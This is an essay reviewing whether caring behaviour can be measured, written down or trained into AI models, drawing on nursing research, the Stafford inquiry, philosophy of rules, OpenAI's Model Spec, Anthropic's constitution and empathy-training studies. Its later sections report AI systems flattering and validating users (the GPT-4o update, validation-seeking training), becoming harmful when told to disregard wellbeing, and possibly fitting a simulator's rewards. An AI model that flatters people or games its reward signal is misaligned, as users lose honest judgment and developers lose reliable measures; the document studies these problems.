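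The most rigorous studies were more encouraging. Of the ten with randomised control groups and sound measures, eight found an increase and two had mixed results. In one study of doctors, scores rose on the patient-rated CARE measure but not on two scales where doctors rated themselves. If the researchers had used only the self-ratings, they would have missed a change that patients could see.

Research on compassion has not built much on this. *Compassion in healthcare* found only four intervention studies among 50 published between 2015 and 2020, compared with ten in the previous review. It also notes a lack of randomised trials and of studies that follow staff long enough to see whether they keep the skills.

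Creating Learning Environments for Compassionate Care (CLECC) is a British programme that trains ward teams together. Team members observe one another's practice, hold short discussions during shifts and reflect on difficult cases, while ward managers meet separately to support each other. Gould, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) ran a pilot trial on six wards in two hospitals, with four wards using the programme, and assessed it through observers' ratings of staff interactions, patients' reports and staff questionnaires. Interactions were rated slightly better on the CLECC wards, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and the trial was too small to show whether the programme works. In a related study of how staff used the programme, Bridges and colleagues found that teams needed their managers' support and a manageable workload to keep the activities going.

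A more recent programme combined training with better conditions for nurses. *Humanistic nursing care management strategies* (Lv, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese hospital that taught nurses communication scripts, had them discuss patients' stories and brought in airline trainers to teach etiquette. The hospital also gave them a scheduling app, a rest day without meetings, and a say in evaluating their head nurses. After about seven months, nurses rated their own caring higher, patients rated the nurses higher, and both groups were more satisfied.

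The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes during those months could have contributed. The nursing department led the programme, and the researchers handed out and collected the nurses' questionnaires at the morning meeting, so a nurse who thought the etiquette lessons were silly might not have felt free to write that. Patients' ratings are better evidence, but the design can't show whether patients responded to the scripts, the rested nurses or both.

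Employers can also select people who already care. The third volume of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry proposed that the nursing regulator consider an aptitude test of applicants' attitudes to caring and compassion. The NHS then promoted values-based recruitment, in which interviewers use structured questions or written scenarios to judge whether an applicant shares its values. There is little evidence that people chosen this way give patients better care. Applicants can also be coached, because anyone who knows the approved values can describe them fluently. A good answer about the widow's fridge is useful evidence that an applicant can recognise what a caring person would do, but it doesn't show whether she would do it when other people are waiting for her.

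### Bad measures, missing nurses and ignored complaints

When care is bad but the figures look good, the cause may be a shortage of staff as well as a poor measure. At Stafford, a better measure would often have changed little, because an accurate count of unanswered buzzers would not have provided anyone to answer them. In May 2008, inspectors found only one emergency consultant, though the specialists' professional body recommended at least four, and found receptionists deciding how urgently patients needed help. After one patient's death, an investigator reported that there had sometimes been only one qualified nurse on the ward. In the 2007 staff survey, only 17 per cent thought there were enough staff to do the job properly.

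Other failures happened because people with authority didn't act on problems that staff had reported. Donnelly had told her managers what was happening, and the trust had a policy that promised to protect staff who spoke out. But colleagues threatened her, and after late shifts she was too frightened to walk to her car alone. The trust returned the senior nurses she had complained about to the department without reaching a clear conclusion, and she left. Former colleagues told her that her experience had put them off raising concerns.

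These causes also reinforce one another. A financial target can lead managers to employ fewer nurses, which makes a waiting-time target harder to meet honestly. Nurses who are afraid of their managers then have a reason to falsify the recorded times. Replacing the four-hour target with a compassion questionnaire would leave most of these causes in place, and the same managers could press staff to get better answers.

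Measurement helped most at Stafford when the regulator, from outside the trust, noticed the death rates, asked for an explanation and sent inspectors. A bad figure can justify a visit even if it turns out to be a coding error. Neglect is also easier to specify than good care. Leaving a patient without water or in soiled sheets is wrong in almost any circumstances, whereas sitting down for a chat may be right for one patient and unwelcome to another. Francis proposed fundamental standards against this kind of neglect, with no breach to be tolerated, because the existing system had mixed minimum requirements with aspirations to improve.

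Feedback to carers has a weaker record. Dementia Care Mapping, for example, showed no clear benefit in the EPIC trial. Feedback is more likely to help if it arrives while the carer can still act on it and she has the time and authority to change her work. A carer can respond at once when the widow pushes her soup away, but a survey result that reaches a manager nine months later can't help the patient who complained.

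Measurement did the most harm when one number affected people's jobs and the same people kept the records. Francis recommended checking standards in as many ways as possible, through hospital managers, local people, those who buy care and the regulator, so that no single method or organisation decided the result. A developer could apply this to the kitchen assistant by keeping some evidence out of training, such as the widow's weight and her daughter's reports, and investigating if either got worse. The system would find this evidence harder to distort because training would never directly reward it for doing so. But if the company kept releasing whichever version did best on the daughter's reports, those reports would gradually become a target too.

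## Whether care can be written down as rules, rubrics or principles

A developer who distrusts scores could describe good care in writing and train a model to follow the description. Some philosophers think nobody could ever write such a description. Others reply that people learn what caring is from a limited number of examples, so there must be something definite for them to learn. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents about how their models should treat people, and both use these documents in training.

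### Why care might resist rules

The philosopher John McDowell gave the best-known version of the argument in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) and "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). He argued that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what a situation requires of her, and that this sensitivity doesn't come from consulting a rule. If people tried to write her outlook down as rules, they would eventually find a case where applying the rules mechanically seemed wrong to them. McDowell took this partly from Aristotle, who held that generalisations in ethics are true only for the most part.

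The argument treats "care" as a thick concept, one that describes something and evaluates it at once. "Cruel" and "brave" are standard examples. Someone who calls a visit caring says something about what happened and also praises it, whereas "the visit lasted forty minutes" only describes. People do sometimes use "care" neutrally, as when Rousse says that drug cartels care about their operations. But developers want good care, and for that sense of the word the argument runs as follows:

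1. "Good care" describes and evaluates at once.
2. If two visits were alike in every non-evaluative respect, including the people's histories and circumstances, both would be good care or neither would.
3. The visits that count as good care nevertheless have nothing in common that anyone could state without evaluative words.
4. A rule that someone could apply without grasping the evaluation would have to state such a common feature.
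5. So no rule of that kind picks out good care in new cases.

Under the second premise, the quality of a visit depends entirely on ordinary facts, which keeps care from becoming mysterious. The third premise, which philosophers call shapelessness, is the controversial one. McDowell supports it by imagining an outsider who tries to master a community's word without sharing, even in imagination, the concern behind it. The outsider could list everything people had applied the word to so far but couldn't predict what they would apply it to next. Likewise, someone who saw no reason to worry about a full fridge could study a thousand good visits and see no pattern in when carers stayed, left, made tea or rang a doctor.

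This makes shapelessness plausible but doesn't prove it, because the next rule could work even after many have failed. Even if true, shapelessness allows for rules that work on most evenings, and for rules that contain evaluative words, such as "stay if she needs company".

### Nurses who outgrow their rules

Patricia Benner, an American nursing researcher, reached a similar view by interviewing nurses. For *From Novice to Expert* (1984), she asked 21 pairs, each a beginner and an experienced nurse, about clinical situations both had been through. She interpreted their accounts with a model of skill that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had developed by studying chess players and pilots. The model has five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert.

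A novice nurse needs rules that she can apply without knowing the patient. To check for water retention, for example, she compares the patient's weight and fluid intake and output over several days. Benner thought that an expert no longer relies on such rules to decide what to do. She grasps the situation as a whole, and making her follow the rules can worsen her performance. Benner passed on this expert knowledge mainly through detailed stories of particular patients rather than a longer manual.

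One psychiatric nurse told Benner that she couldn't always justify her judgment that a patient was psychotic, but that she was never wrong. That is hard to believe, partly because a nurse may not hear about the patients she misjudged. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons between clinicians and simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that it deserves trust only where the environment is regular and people get enough feedback to learn. Carers get that feedback on some decisions, such as how hot to serve soup, but they may never learn whether they should have left a widow alone.

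Benner's interviews are good evidence that expert nurses don't consult rules. But Collins's distinction between deliberating and justifying applies here too, and a rule might still describe what the nurses do. Linguists have similarly written down much of the grammar that fluent speakers follow without looking it up.

### If people can learn it, there is something to learn

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against shapelessness in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). People learn moral words from a finite number of examples and then apply them to new cases, often agreeing with one another. If the examples shared no non-evaluative pattern, a learner would have nothing to pick up and could only guess how to apply the word next. Since people plainly aren't guessing, Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that the examples do share such a pattern, though it may be complicated.

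A follower of McDowell can answer that the pattern the learner picks up is evaluative. A child learns "funny" by starting to find things funny, and she might learn "caring" by starting to mind what happens to people. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reply that the child's brain still receives only sights, sounds and its own reactions, so some function from those inputs to her verdicts must describe what she has learned.

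The reply seems right, but even if shapelessness is false, a manual of good care might still be impossible. The function might refer to human reactions at every step, just as a description of jokes soon has to mention what makes people laugh. It might also be far too long for anyone to write or use.

### A pattern nobody can state

Machine learning can fit patterns that nobody can put into words. People recognise a friend's face without being able to say how, and hand-written rules for recognising faces worked much worse than programs that learned from photographs. A language model is a function defined by billions of numerical weights, not by evaluative words. If a model could tell good care from bad as well as the best carers can, its developers would in a sense have codified care, though in a form nobody could read.

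As with the recordings of carers who stayed for tea, though, the model might have learned a different pattern that fits the same examples. Suppose a developer describes each visit by ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the food is untouched and whether the carer stayed. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible visits. If experts label 500 different ones as good or bad care, 524 remain, and there are 2⁵²⁴ ways to label those without contradicting the experts. All of these labellings fit the examples equally well, so which one the model learns depends on the kinds of patterns it tends to pick up. Human learners share the widow's need for food and company, which presumably helps. A language model instead has a great deal of text written by people who share those needs.

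"Intelligible Models for HealthCare" (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a real case of a model learning the wrong pattern. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model consisted of readable rules, and one rule was that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the data because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where extra treatment saved many of them. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned similar mistakes that they couldn't see.

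The kitchen assistant could make the same mistake. If good carers always acted when they found a fridge full of untouched meals, the records might show that those clients did well, and a model trained on them could learn that untouched meals are harmless. A written rule is cruder than a learned pattern, but a nurse can read it and object to it.

### A checklist for the widow's evening

The five items below are an attempt at such a rule for the home-visit case. A carer or an assistant could follow them without much judgment. Each works on many evenings but leads to bad care on some others.

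| Item | An evening when it is bad care | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| If today's meal is untouched, mention it | She is fasting for a blood test | Unless a clinician has told her not to eat |
| Ask why she hasn't eaten | Last night she explained, in tears, that her husband used to choose the meals | Unless she has already explained *adequately* |
| Heat some soup and put it in front of her | She feels sick, and the smell makes it worse | Unless she is *too* unwell |
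| Stay another ten minutes | Her sister is about to ring, and she wants privacy | Unless she has a *good* reason to be alone |
| Tell her daughter tonight | She has asked the carer not to, because her daughter will press her to move into a home | Unless she objects and the danger isn't serious *enough* to override her |

The repair about fasting needs no evaluative words, but the other four do. Numbers can replace some of these words. "Already explained adequately" could become "explained within the last three days", but that fails if she explains on Monday and is dizzy on Wednesday. Adding "unless she has new symptoms" would mean asking about meals every time she sneezes, so the developer will want to write "relevant symptoms", and "relevant" is another evaluative word.

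Sometimes a numerical rule is good enough. British nurses use the Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool, which gives points for a low body mass index, for unplanned weight loss over three to six months, and for acute illness with no food for more than five days. If the widow is 1.60 metres tall and has dropped from 60 kilograms to 56, her body mass index of about 21.9 scores 0 and her weight loss of 6.7 per cent scores 1. A total of 1 means medium risk, and in a hospital or care home the staff would record what she eats for three days. They can reach that score without having to interpret "enough". The tool can help a carer decide when to worry about malnutrition, but the carer still has to work out how to raise the subject with a woman who has just said she's eaten.

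Leaving "enough" in the checklist needn't be a failure either. An experienced carer knows roughly how serious a danger has to be before she breaks a confidence, so the item reminds her to use judgment she already has. McDowell's argument is only about rules for someone who lacks that judgment. It is less clear whether a language model lacks it, because it has learned from millions of uses of words like "enough" and "serious". A target that contains such words relies partly on imitation, as any rubric does.

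### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains its new Spec by saying that models have to understand human values so that they can use good judgment where their instructions don't address the situation. McDowell would recognise this reason. In a post from earlier in 2026, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes the Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour that contains both background values and explicit rules, and says it changes individual elements as it learns from use. This resembles the repairs to the widow's checklist, with the difficult cases coming from hundreds of millions of people.

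*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, compares the October text of the Model Spec with the August version. Under the new heading "Act with care", OpenAI tells the model that its work affects people besides the user, including those who figure in a task and those who rely on the result. The model should follow the social and professional norms of the setting. Where those norms allow several reasonable approaches and the user might want to compare them, it should briefly explain the main trade-offs.

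Much of this is conscientious work, and a good accountant could meet the standard. Guidance closer to care ethics appears under other headings. In its guidance on human agency, OpenAI asks the model to encourage people's relationships with others without replacing them, and not to answer a request for help with an unwanted lecture. OpenAI also asks the model to distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred, much as Noddings separates expressed from inferred needs.

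In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model places the order straight away, which ignores the earlier request, or flatly refuses, which gives that request too much weight. In the approved reply, the model asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

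A model can learn more from contrasts like this than from a rule against impulsive orders, because they exclude two simple patterns. Still, the user supplied the standard in advance. The widow hasn't asked anyone to monitor her meals, so a developer would have to specify whether the assistant may bring them up anyway. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations already favour the same answer, so the examples don't teach the model what to do when considerations conflict. If so, they also do little to narrow down which pattern it learns.

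OpenAI attaches a level of authority to each principle. No instruction can override a "Root" principle, while a "Guideline" gives way when the context clearly calls for it. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI wants as many instructions as possible at the Guideline level, to leave users the most discretion and avoid being overprotective. These guidelines are what Aristotle called generalisations that hold for the most part, and the model has to judge when the context clearly calls for an exception.

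OpenAI removed most of its guidance on style in October, including instructions to be warm and to love humanity, and now relies on users' preferences instead. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. The change may make little difference if care is a practice, because a model can do reliable work without warmth. But if care is an attitude, OpenAI deleted the sentence that came closest to requiring it.

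Anthropic relies less on rules. In the constitution, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to give "appropriate weight" to a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or dishonest. They consider reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. When someone comes for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to. *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* quotes a passage in which Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because they get real value and not out of compulsion.

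Anthropic also worries that training Claude on a bad rule could do harm well beyond the cases the rule covers, though the constitution presents this as a risk and not as an experimental finding. For example, if Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when this wouldn't help the person, Claude might generalise to being the sort of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Nurses described much the same thing when they valued the rounding form as proof that they had done their job.

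Phrases like "appropriate weight" also came back in the widow's checklist. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, criticise Anthropic for leaving ethical terms undefined and recommend anchoring them in human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That would give outsiders a text that Anthropic doesn't control. But the Declaration itself uses thick terms such as "dignity" and "degrading", which also need interpretation. Help with that would come from the courts and committees that have spent decades applying similar words in later treaties, though few of their cases concern everyday situations such as a woman saying she has already had her supper.

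Independent advice on writing such documents is scarce. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers a taxonomy and some guidance for developers, and lists eight open problems.

### How a document gets into training

To give a model the values a company has published, developers have to turn the text into training that changes the model's weights. Anthropic described one method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The model writes a reply, criticises it against a written principle and revises it, and the developers fine-tune the model on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of replies using the same principles, and the developers train a reward model on its choices instead of human raters' choices. In the widow's case, the principle might be "choose the reply that shows more care for her".

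Very short texts can work surprisingly well. In "Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI" (2023), Anthropic researchers trained models on roughly one principle, to do what is best for humanity. The largest models generalised from it and became harmless assistants that expressed no particular interest in power, though more detailed constitutions still gave finer control over specific harms. One sentence can't specify what is best for humanity, so the models must have drawn on what they had already learned from human writing, and the principle mostly determined which part they used.

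Anthropic now explains its reasons at length in the constitution, and it thinks this makes the text more likely to cultivate good values during training. Claude uses the document to produce training material, including conversations where the constitution might matter, replies that fit the constitution's values, and rankings of possible replies. But Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and OpenAI admits something similar. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is testing new training methods to teach its models the values in the Spec. OpenAI had published no results from these methods when it released the October text.

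Character training applies the same techniques to a model's traits. In the version Anthropic described in 2024, Claude generates messages relevant to a trait, writes several replies in keeping with it, and ranks them. The rankings become training data. In "Open Character Training" (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published a method that other researchers can repeat. They wrote short constitutions for eleven personas, one deeply caring and another malevolent, and trained three small open models on each. These personas held up better against prompts designed to break them than personas created by instructions alone or by steering the model's internal activity. The models' scores on common tests of ability hardly changed.

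These results show that a page of text can produce a stable manner. However, the tests relied largely on whether another model could recognise the persona from its writing, so a deeply caring persona could pass by sounding tender while it sent the carer home. The same method also produced a convincing malevolent character, which suggests that it trains whatever the text describes.

Developers can also introduce such material earlier. "Alignment Pretraining" (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the text from which models first learn language. In test scenarios, the models chose misaligned actions 9 per cent of the time, down from 45 per cent. The scenarios gave the models a fixed set of actions to choose from. This is easier than noticing that there is a choice to make, as the carer does when she puts the milk away.

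### How OpenAI graded replies to people in distress

OpenAI's work on conversations about distress is the most detailed published case of a company turning experts' ideas of a caring reply into a training target. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company wrote guides, called taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and the ideal and undesired replies to them. OpenAI used these guides to train and evaluate the model. Psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal replies, analysed and rated the model's replies, or gave OpenAI general advice.

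OpenAI estimates that substandard replies in actual use fell by 65 to 80 per cent compared with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. It also ran tests, graded by another model, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each type, and asked clinicians to rate more than 1,800 replies.

| Type of conversation | Fall in non-compliant replies in actual use | Automated grade, August to October | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
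|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

The automated grades improved most. For severe symptoms, their failure rate fell by 89 per cent, from 73 per cent to 8, while clinicians saw a fall of 39 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the automated figure is relative to the August model, while the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which is older. heise's *ChatGPT* says it is unclear why OpenAI changed the comparison. The gap could mean that training fitted the taxonomy more closely than it fitted clinicians' judgment, or only that GPT-4o had a lower failure rate than the August model to begin with.

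It is also slightly uncertain what the automated grades measure. In the blog post, they are the share of replies that complied with "desired" behaviour. In the technical addendum, OpenAI gives almost identical scores for emotional reliance and mental health but describes them as the share of replies free of content that its policies disallow. Avoiding disallowed content is a much lower standard than responding with care. A reply that only gave the widow a helpline number might meet the lower standard.

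Clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 per cent of the replies, a level of agreement OpenAI calls fair. If they had rated half the replies undesirable, chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, and 74 per cent, the middle of the range, would give a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.48. If they had rated only 30 per cent undesirable, kappa would be about 0.38. An automated score of 97 per cent therefore means that the grader marked 97 replies in 100 as consistent with one written version of a standard about which experts often disagree, not that clinicians would approve of that many.

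The target also depends on noticing who is in distress. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that even an accurate detector will raise many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of these messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million messages, it would catch 99 of the 100 real cases but also flag 9,999 others, so only about one flagged message in a hundred would be real. A nurse who was wrong that often when she asked about bruises would soon stop asking, or people would stop answering her. OpenAI can reduce the harm of false alarms by responding gently to flagged messages, roughly as a carer does when she raises a concern without accusing anyone.

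Its published example of emotional reliance is a user who says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. Noddings would probably approve of the question. But the widow might say the same thing at three in the morning, two months after the funeral, and be told that she deserves connection with others. That might prompt her to ring her sister the first night, but it would sound scripted by the fifth.

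### Benchmarks of care for wellbeing

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that lets developers compare models, and several now cover users' health or wellbeing. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 doctors. Meeting a criterion can add or subtract points, and some criteria reward a model for seeking missing information before it gives advice. Most were written by a doctor who had read the conversation they apply to. This is roughly what McDowell would predict: experts can say what a good reply needs once they have a case in front of them, but they can't work it out from a general list alone. For these criteria, a doctor has already noticed what matters in the conversation before a model grades the reply.

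The Flourishing AI Benchmark (2025) instead starts from a general account of a good life, with seven dimensions that include close relationships, health, and meaning and purpose. Of the 28 models in its first round, the best scored 72 out of 100. The benchmark combines the dimensions with a geometric mean, which penalises a low score more than an ordinary average does. A model with 90 on six dimensions and 30 on the seventh would score 77, where an ordinary average would give 81. The geometric mean partly avoids the fault in the compassion questionnaire, where high marks for kindness could hide a failure to understand the patient. Someone still had to choose the seven dimensions, though, and one of them, faith and spirituality, may matter a great deal to the widow or not at all.

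HumaneBench, which Building Humane Technology released in November 2025, tests whether AI models still behave well under pressure. Its roughly 800 scenarios include a teenager who asks whether to skip meals to lose weight. The testers ran each model with its ordinary settings, then with instructions to put wellbeing first, and then with instructions to disregard it. Every model did better when told to put wellbeing first, and most became actively harmful when told to disregard it. So the models could apply the principles when asked, but most treated them more like an instruction than a commitment. Human carers would probably also behave worse if an employer told them to ignore their clients' welfare, but one hopes that more than a few would refuse.

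All three benchmarks use other models for most or all of the grading, and these results come from models that developers have since replaced. A newer model's higher score could come from better conduct or from training on similar criteria.

### Civic AI and the language of care

The companies' documents and most of the benchmarks judge how a single model treats a person. Researchers at Oxford want to apply care ethics to the whole arrangement in which people use AI. Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* sets out a proposal by Caroline Green and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, that turns Tronto's phases into design principles:

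- attentiveness, for instance through tools that bring out the views of people whom others overlook
- responsibility, meaning that systems can be held to account
- competence, or help that is feasible, effective and suited to its context
- responsiveness, which requires a system to adjust in the light of what a community says
- solidarity, so that conflict can turn into cooperation

The project adds a sixth principle of its own, symbiosis. Under this principle, AI should belong to the communities that use it and do enough for them without trying to do ever more. An assistant that a village ran for its older residents might fit this better than one whose maker profits from longer conversations.

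The proposal keeps Tronto's idea that care is a process people can correct, and it doesn't require specifying the right outcome in advance. But it leaves most of the work of turning care into rules undone, because "context-sensitive interventions" is no easier to check than "appropriate care". For attentiveness, the project suggests checking which affected groups are missing from the record. That is useful for a city consulting its residents after a flood, but a system could hear from every group of widows and still not notice that one widow is leaving her meals untouched. The institute presents Civic AI as a complement to existing alignment methods, mainly for situations in which many people and AI systems have to get along.

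Emmer De Albuquerque Green also co-wrote the Oxford essay on companies' language of care. Green and colleagues use "care-washing" for products that sound concerned about people's wellbeing while serving the company's interests. They point out that the caring thing is often to discourage someone from using a product, which a company has a commercial reason not to do. They also worry that the data companies collect in care homes records people's vulnerability, and that governments may spend less on carers because AI seems to meet the need.

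The essay doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic adopted the language in bad faith, and both companies warn against unhealthy dependence in their texts. But a company's interests can shape what it writes. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) said it needed, among other things, to protect itself from legal and reputational harm. Sending every sad person to a professional serves that aim well, whether or not it helps the person.

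Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues want named risks, minimum standards and enforceable accountability, with carers and the people they look after helping to write them. A joint project between the Oxford institute and FamTech.org, an American group for technology in caregiving, is drafting such standards. Like the fundamental standards that Francis proposed for hospitals, these don't need to define good care. A standard could require the maker of a kitchen assistant to let the widow see what it records about her meals, and to give her notice before switching it off. An inspector could check both requirements without deciding whether the assistant cares.

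## Training on the receiver's reaction

Principles and rubrics describe good care before anyone has met the person who will receive it. A developer could instead reward the model whenever that person responds well. This is the most direct way to build uptake into training, and the widow, rather than strangers, would judge the care she receives.

The easiest signal to collect is an immediate rating, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply. A developer could also record what the widow does or thinks later, such as whether she still uses the kitchen assistant in a month or is glad it asked about the fridge. Both signals need real people, who respond slowly and could be hurt by a clumsy experiment. Some research teams have therefore trained models on the reactions of simulated people.

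### Rewards from simulated feelings

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to play people in distress while a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to support them. Each simulated person has a personality, a detailed backstory and an intention they must not reveal. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the person wants to hear that they are not at fault. In another 66 they want help reflecting on what happened, in 63 they want someone to listen, and in 58 they want advice that works.

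The widow's evening could be one of these scenarios, with the hidden intention that someone should listen to her. A training conversation would then run like this:

1. The simulated widow says that she has eaten and the carer can go. Her emotion score starts at, say, 50 out of 100.
2. The assistant replies.
3. DeepSeek-V3 works through fixed questions about the reply: what the assistant meant, whether it fits her hidden intention, and what she thinks and feels about it. It then moves her score by up to 10 points in either direction.
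4. DeepSeek-V3 writes her next message in a mood that suits the new score.
5. The conversation ends when her score reaches 100, when it falls so low that she breaks off, or after a set number of turns.
6. The reward is her final score divided by 100, and training makes the replies from high-scoring conversations more likely.

Suppose the assistant mentions the food, and her score drops to 43. She then admits that she hates eating alone, the assistant listens, and after three more turns her score is 71. The reward is 0.71, whereas a cheerful goodbye that left her at 56 would have given 0.56. Because the reward depends on her final score, training can favour an awkward question that makes her feel better by the end.

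The best version of the Qwen model wrote out its reasoning before each reply. Its average score on 100 test scenarios rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent. Other skills changed little. Mathematics fell from 77.8 to 76.6 and instruction-following from 70.4 to 68.6, while programming rose slightly. The model's manner changed much more, as it praised people and empathised with them far more often, though it still rarely gave advice.

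Wang and colleagues also tried a more demanding simulator, whose characters hid more of what they felt and warmed to fewer replies. Training on them worked less well. The model scored only 66.4 on the standard test, and 19.8 if it didn't reason first. Wang and colleagues suggest that reserved people give a weak model too little feedback to learn from. The widow who says she is fine is also reserved, so the method may work worst for people whose needs are hardest to see.

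Later methods change the reward. *Echo-N1* (2025) combines a score for empathy with one for sounding human. *EmoLLM* (2026) describes RLFF-ESC, which rewards a reply for how the conversation would turn out in simulation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that most rubrics keep the same priorities throughout a conversation, although someone may need reassurance first, then understanding, and only later advice. Mol would probably agree, but would expect the order to vary from person to person.

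### What the simulator was checked against

Wang and colleagues' "verifiable" rewards can be verified only in the sense that a researcher can read the written reasoning for each change in the score. Nobody can check whether a simulated person felt better. DeepSeek-V3 also played the people in the tests by default, so part of the rise from 13 to 79 may come from learning what DeepSeek-V3 rewards.

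*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the simulator's emotion scores and ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire from counselling research about whether a helper understands and respects the client. DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire in place of a client, after reading the inner thoughts that the simulator had written for its characters. The emotion scores also had a correlation of 0.79 with DeepSeek-V3's ratings of conversation quality. When other language models played the distressed people, the chatbots ranked in much the same order, with correlations of at least 0.84. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one model's quirks, although models that learned from similar text could share a mistake.

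In one of the tests, four human annotators read 100 excerpts and predicted whether the person's mood would rise or fall. The simulator agreed with them 85 per cent of the time on average, and they agreed with one another 79 per cent of the time. This is decent evidence that the simulator predicts what an onlooker would expect. But nobody rated their own conversation, and onlookers can misjudge how someone feels, as the weak agreement between care-home residents' relatives and staff suggests.

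### Whose reactions shape the model

Even with an accurate simulator, the developer would still have to decide which people to simulate. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) retrained the Qwen model in the RLVER environment and varied only the share of simulated people who want validation. They put that share at 24.6 per cent in the original mix, which matches the combined share of the 66 scenarios where someone wants to hear that they are not at fault and the 57 where someone wants praise for what they did.

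They tested each version on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged half of these posters to be at fault. Before the training, the model told 34 per cent of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Each extra ten percentage points of validation-seekers in training raised that figure by three to four points. With no validation-seekers, it stayed between 34 and 36 per cent.

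The model might have lost the ability to tell who was at fault, or it might have become readier to endorse everyone. Signal-detection theory separates the two. If H is the share of blameless posters whom the model endorses, F is the share of at-fault posters whom it endorses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here d′ measures how well the model tells the groups apart, and a lower c means that it endorses people more readily. The original model endorsed 61 per cent of the blameless (H) and 34 per cent of those at fault (F), which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. When half of the simulated people wanted validation, c fell by about 0.46 and d′ rose slightly, which means the model endorsed roughly 79 per cent of the blameless and 49 per cent of those at fault.

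The training raised endorsement almost as much when at-fault posters asked to be told directly if they were wrong (11 points) as when they didn't (13 points). An assistant trained on the reactions of many people who want to hear that they did nothing wrong could likewise become more likely to reassure the widow, who never asked for reassurance.

Once the training conversations stated what each person wanted, the model endorsed at least 96 per cent of people who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with most others. Its judgments matched who was at fault no better than before.

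Zhang, Xie and colleagues also tested empathy-trained models released by other teams. Five of the six usable models were more likely than their original versions to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. In one of them, Kardia-R1, the rate rose from 30 to 64 per cent. These comparisons are weaker evidence, because the models differ from their originals in more than the mix of users. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy did not detect the shift in the retrained models. The effect could be much smaller in the leading chatbots, which are far larger than the model used in the main experiment and whose developers combine many reward signals.

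### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that gave real users' reactions more influence over ChatGPT. OpenAI says it normally trains on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and in line with its Model Spec, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

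The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made this worse because they can favour agreeable replies. Because OpenAI combined several changes, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings alone contributed.

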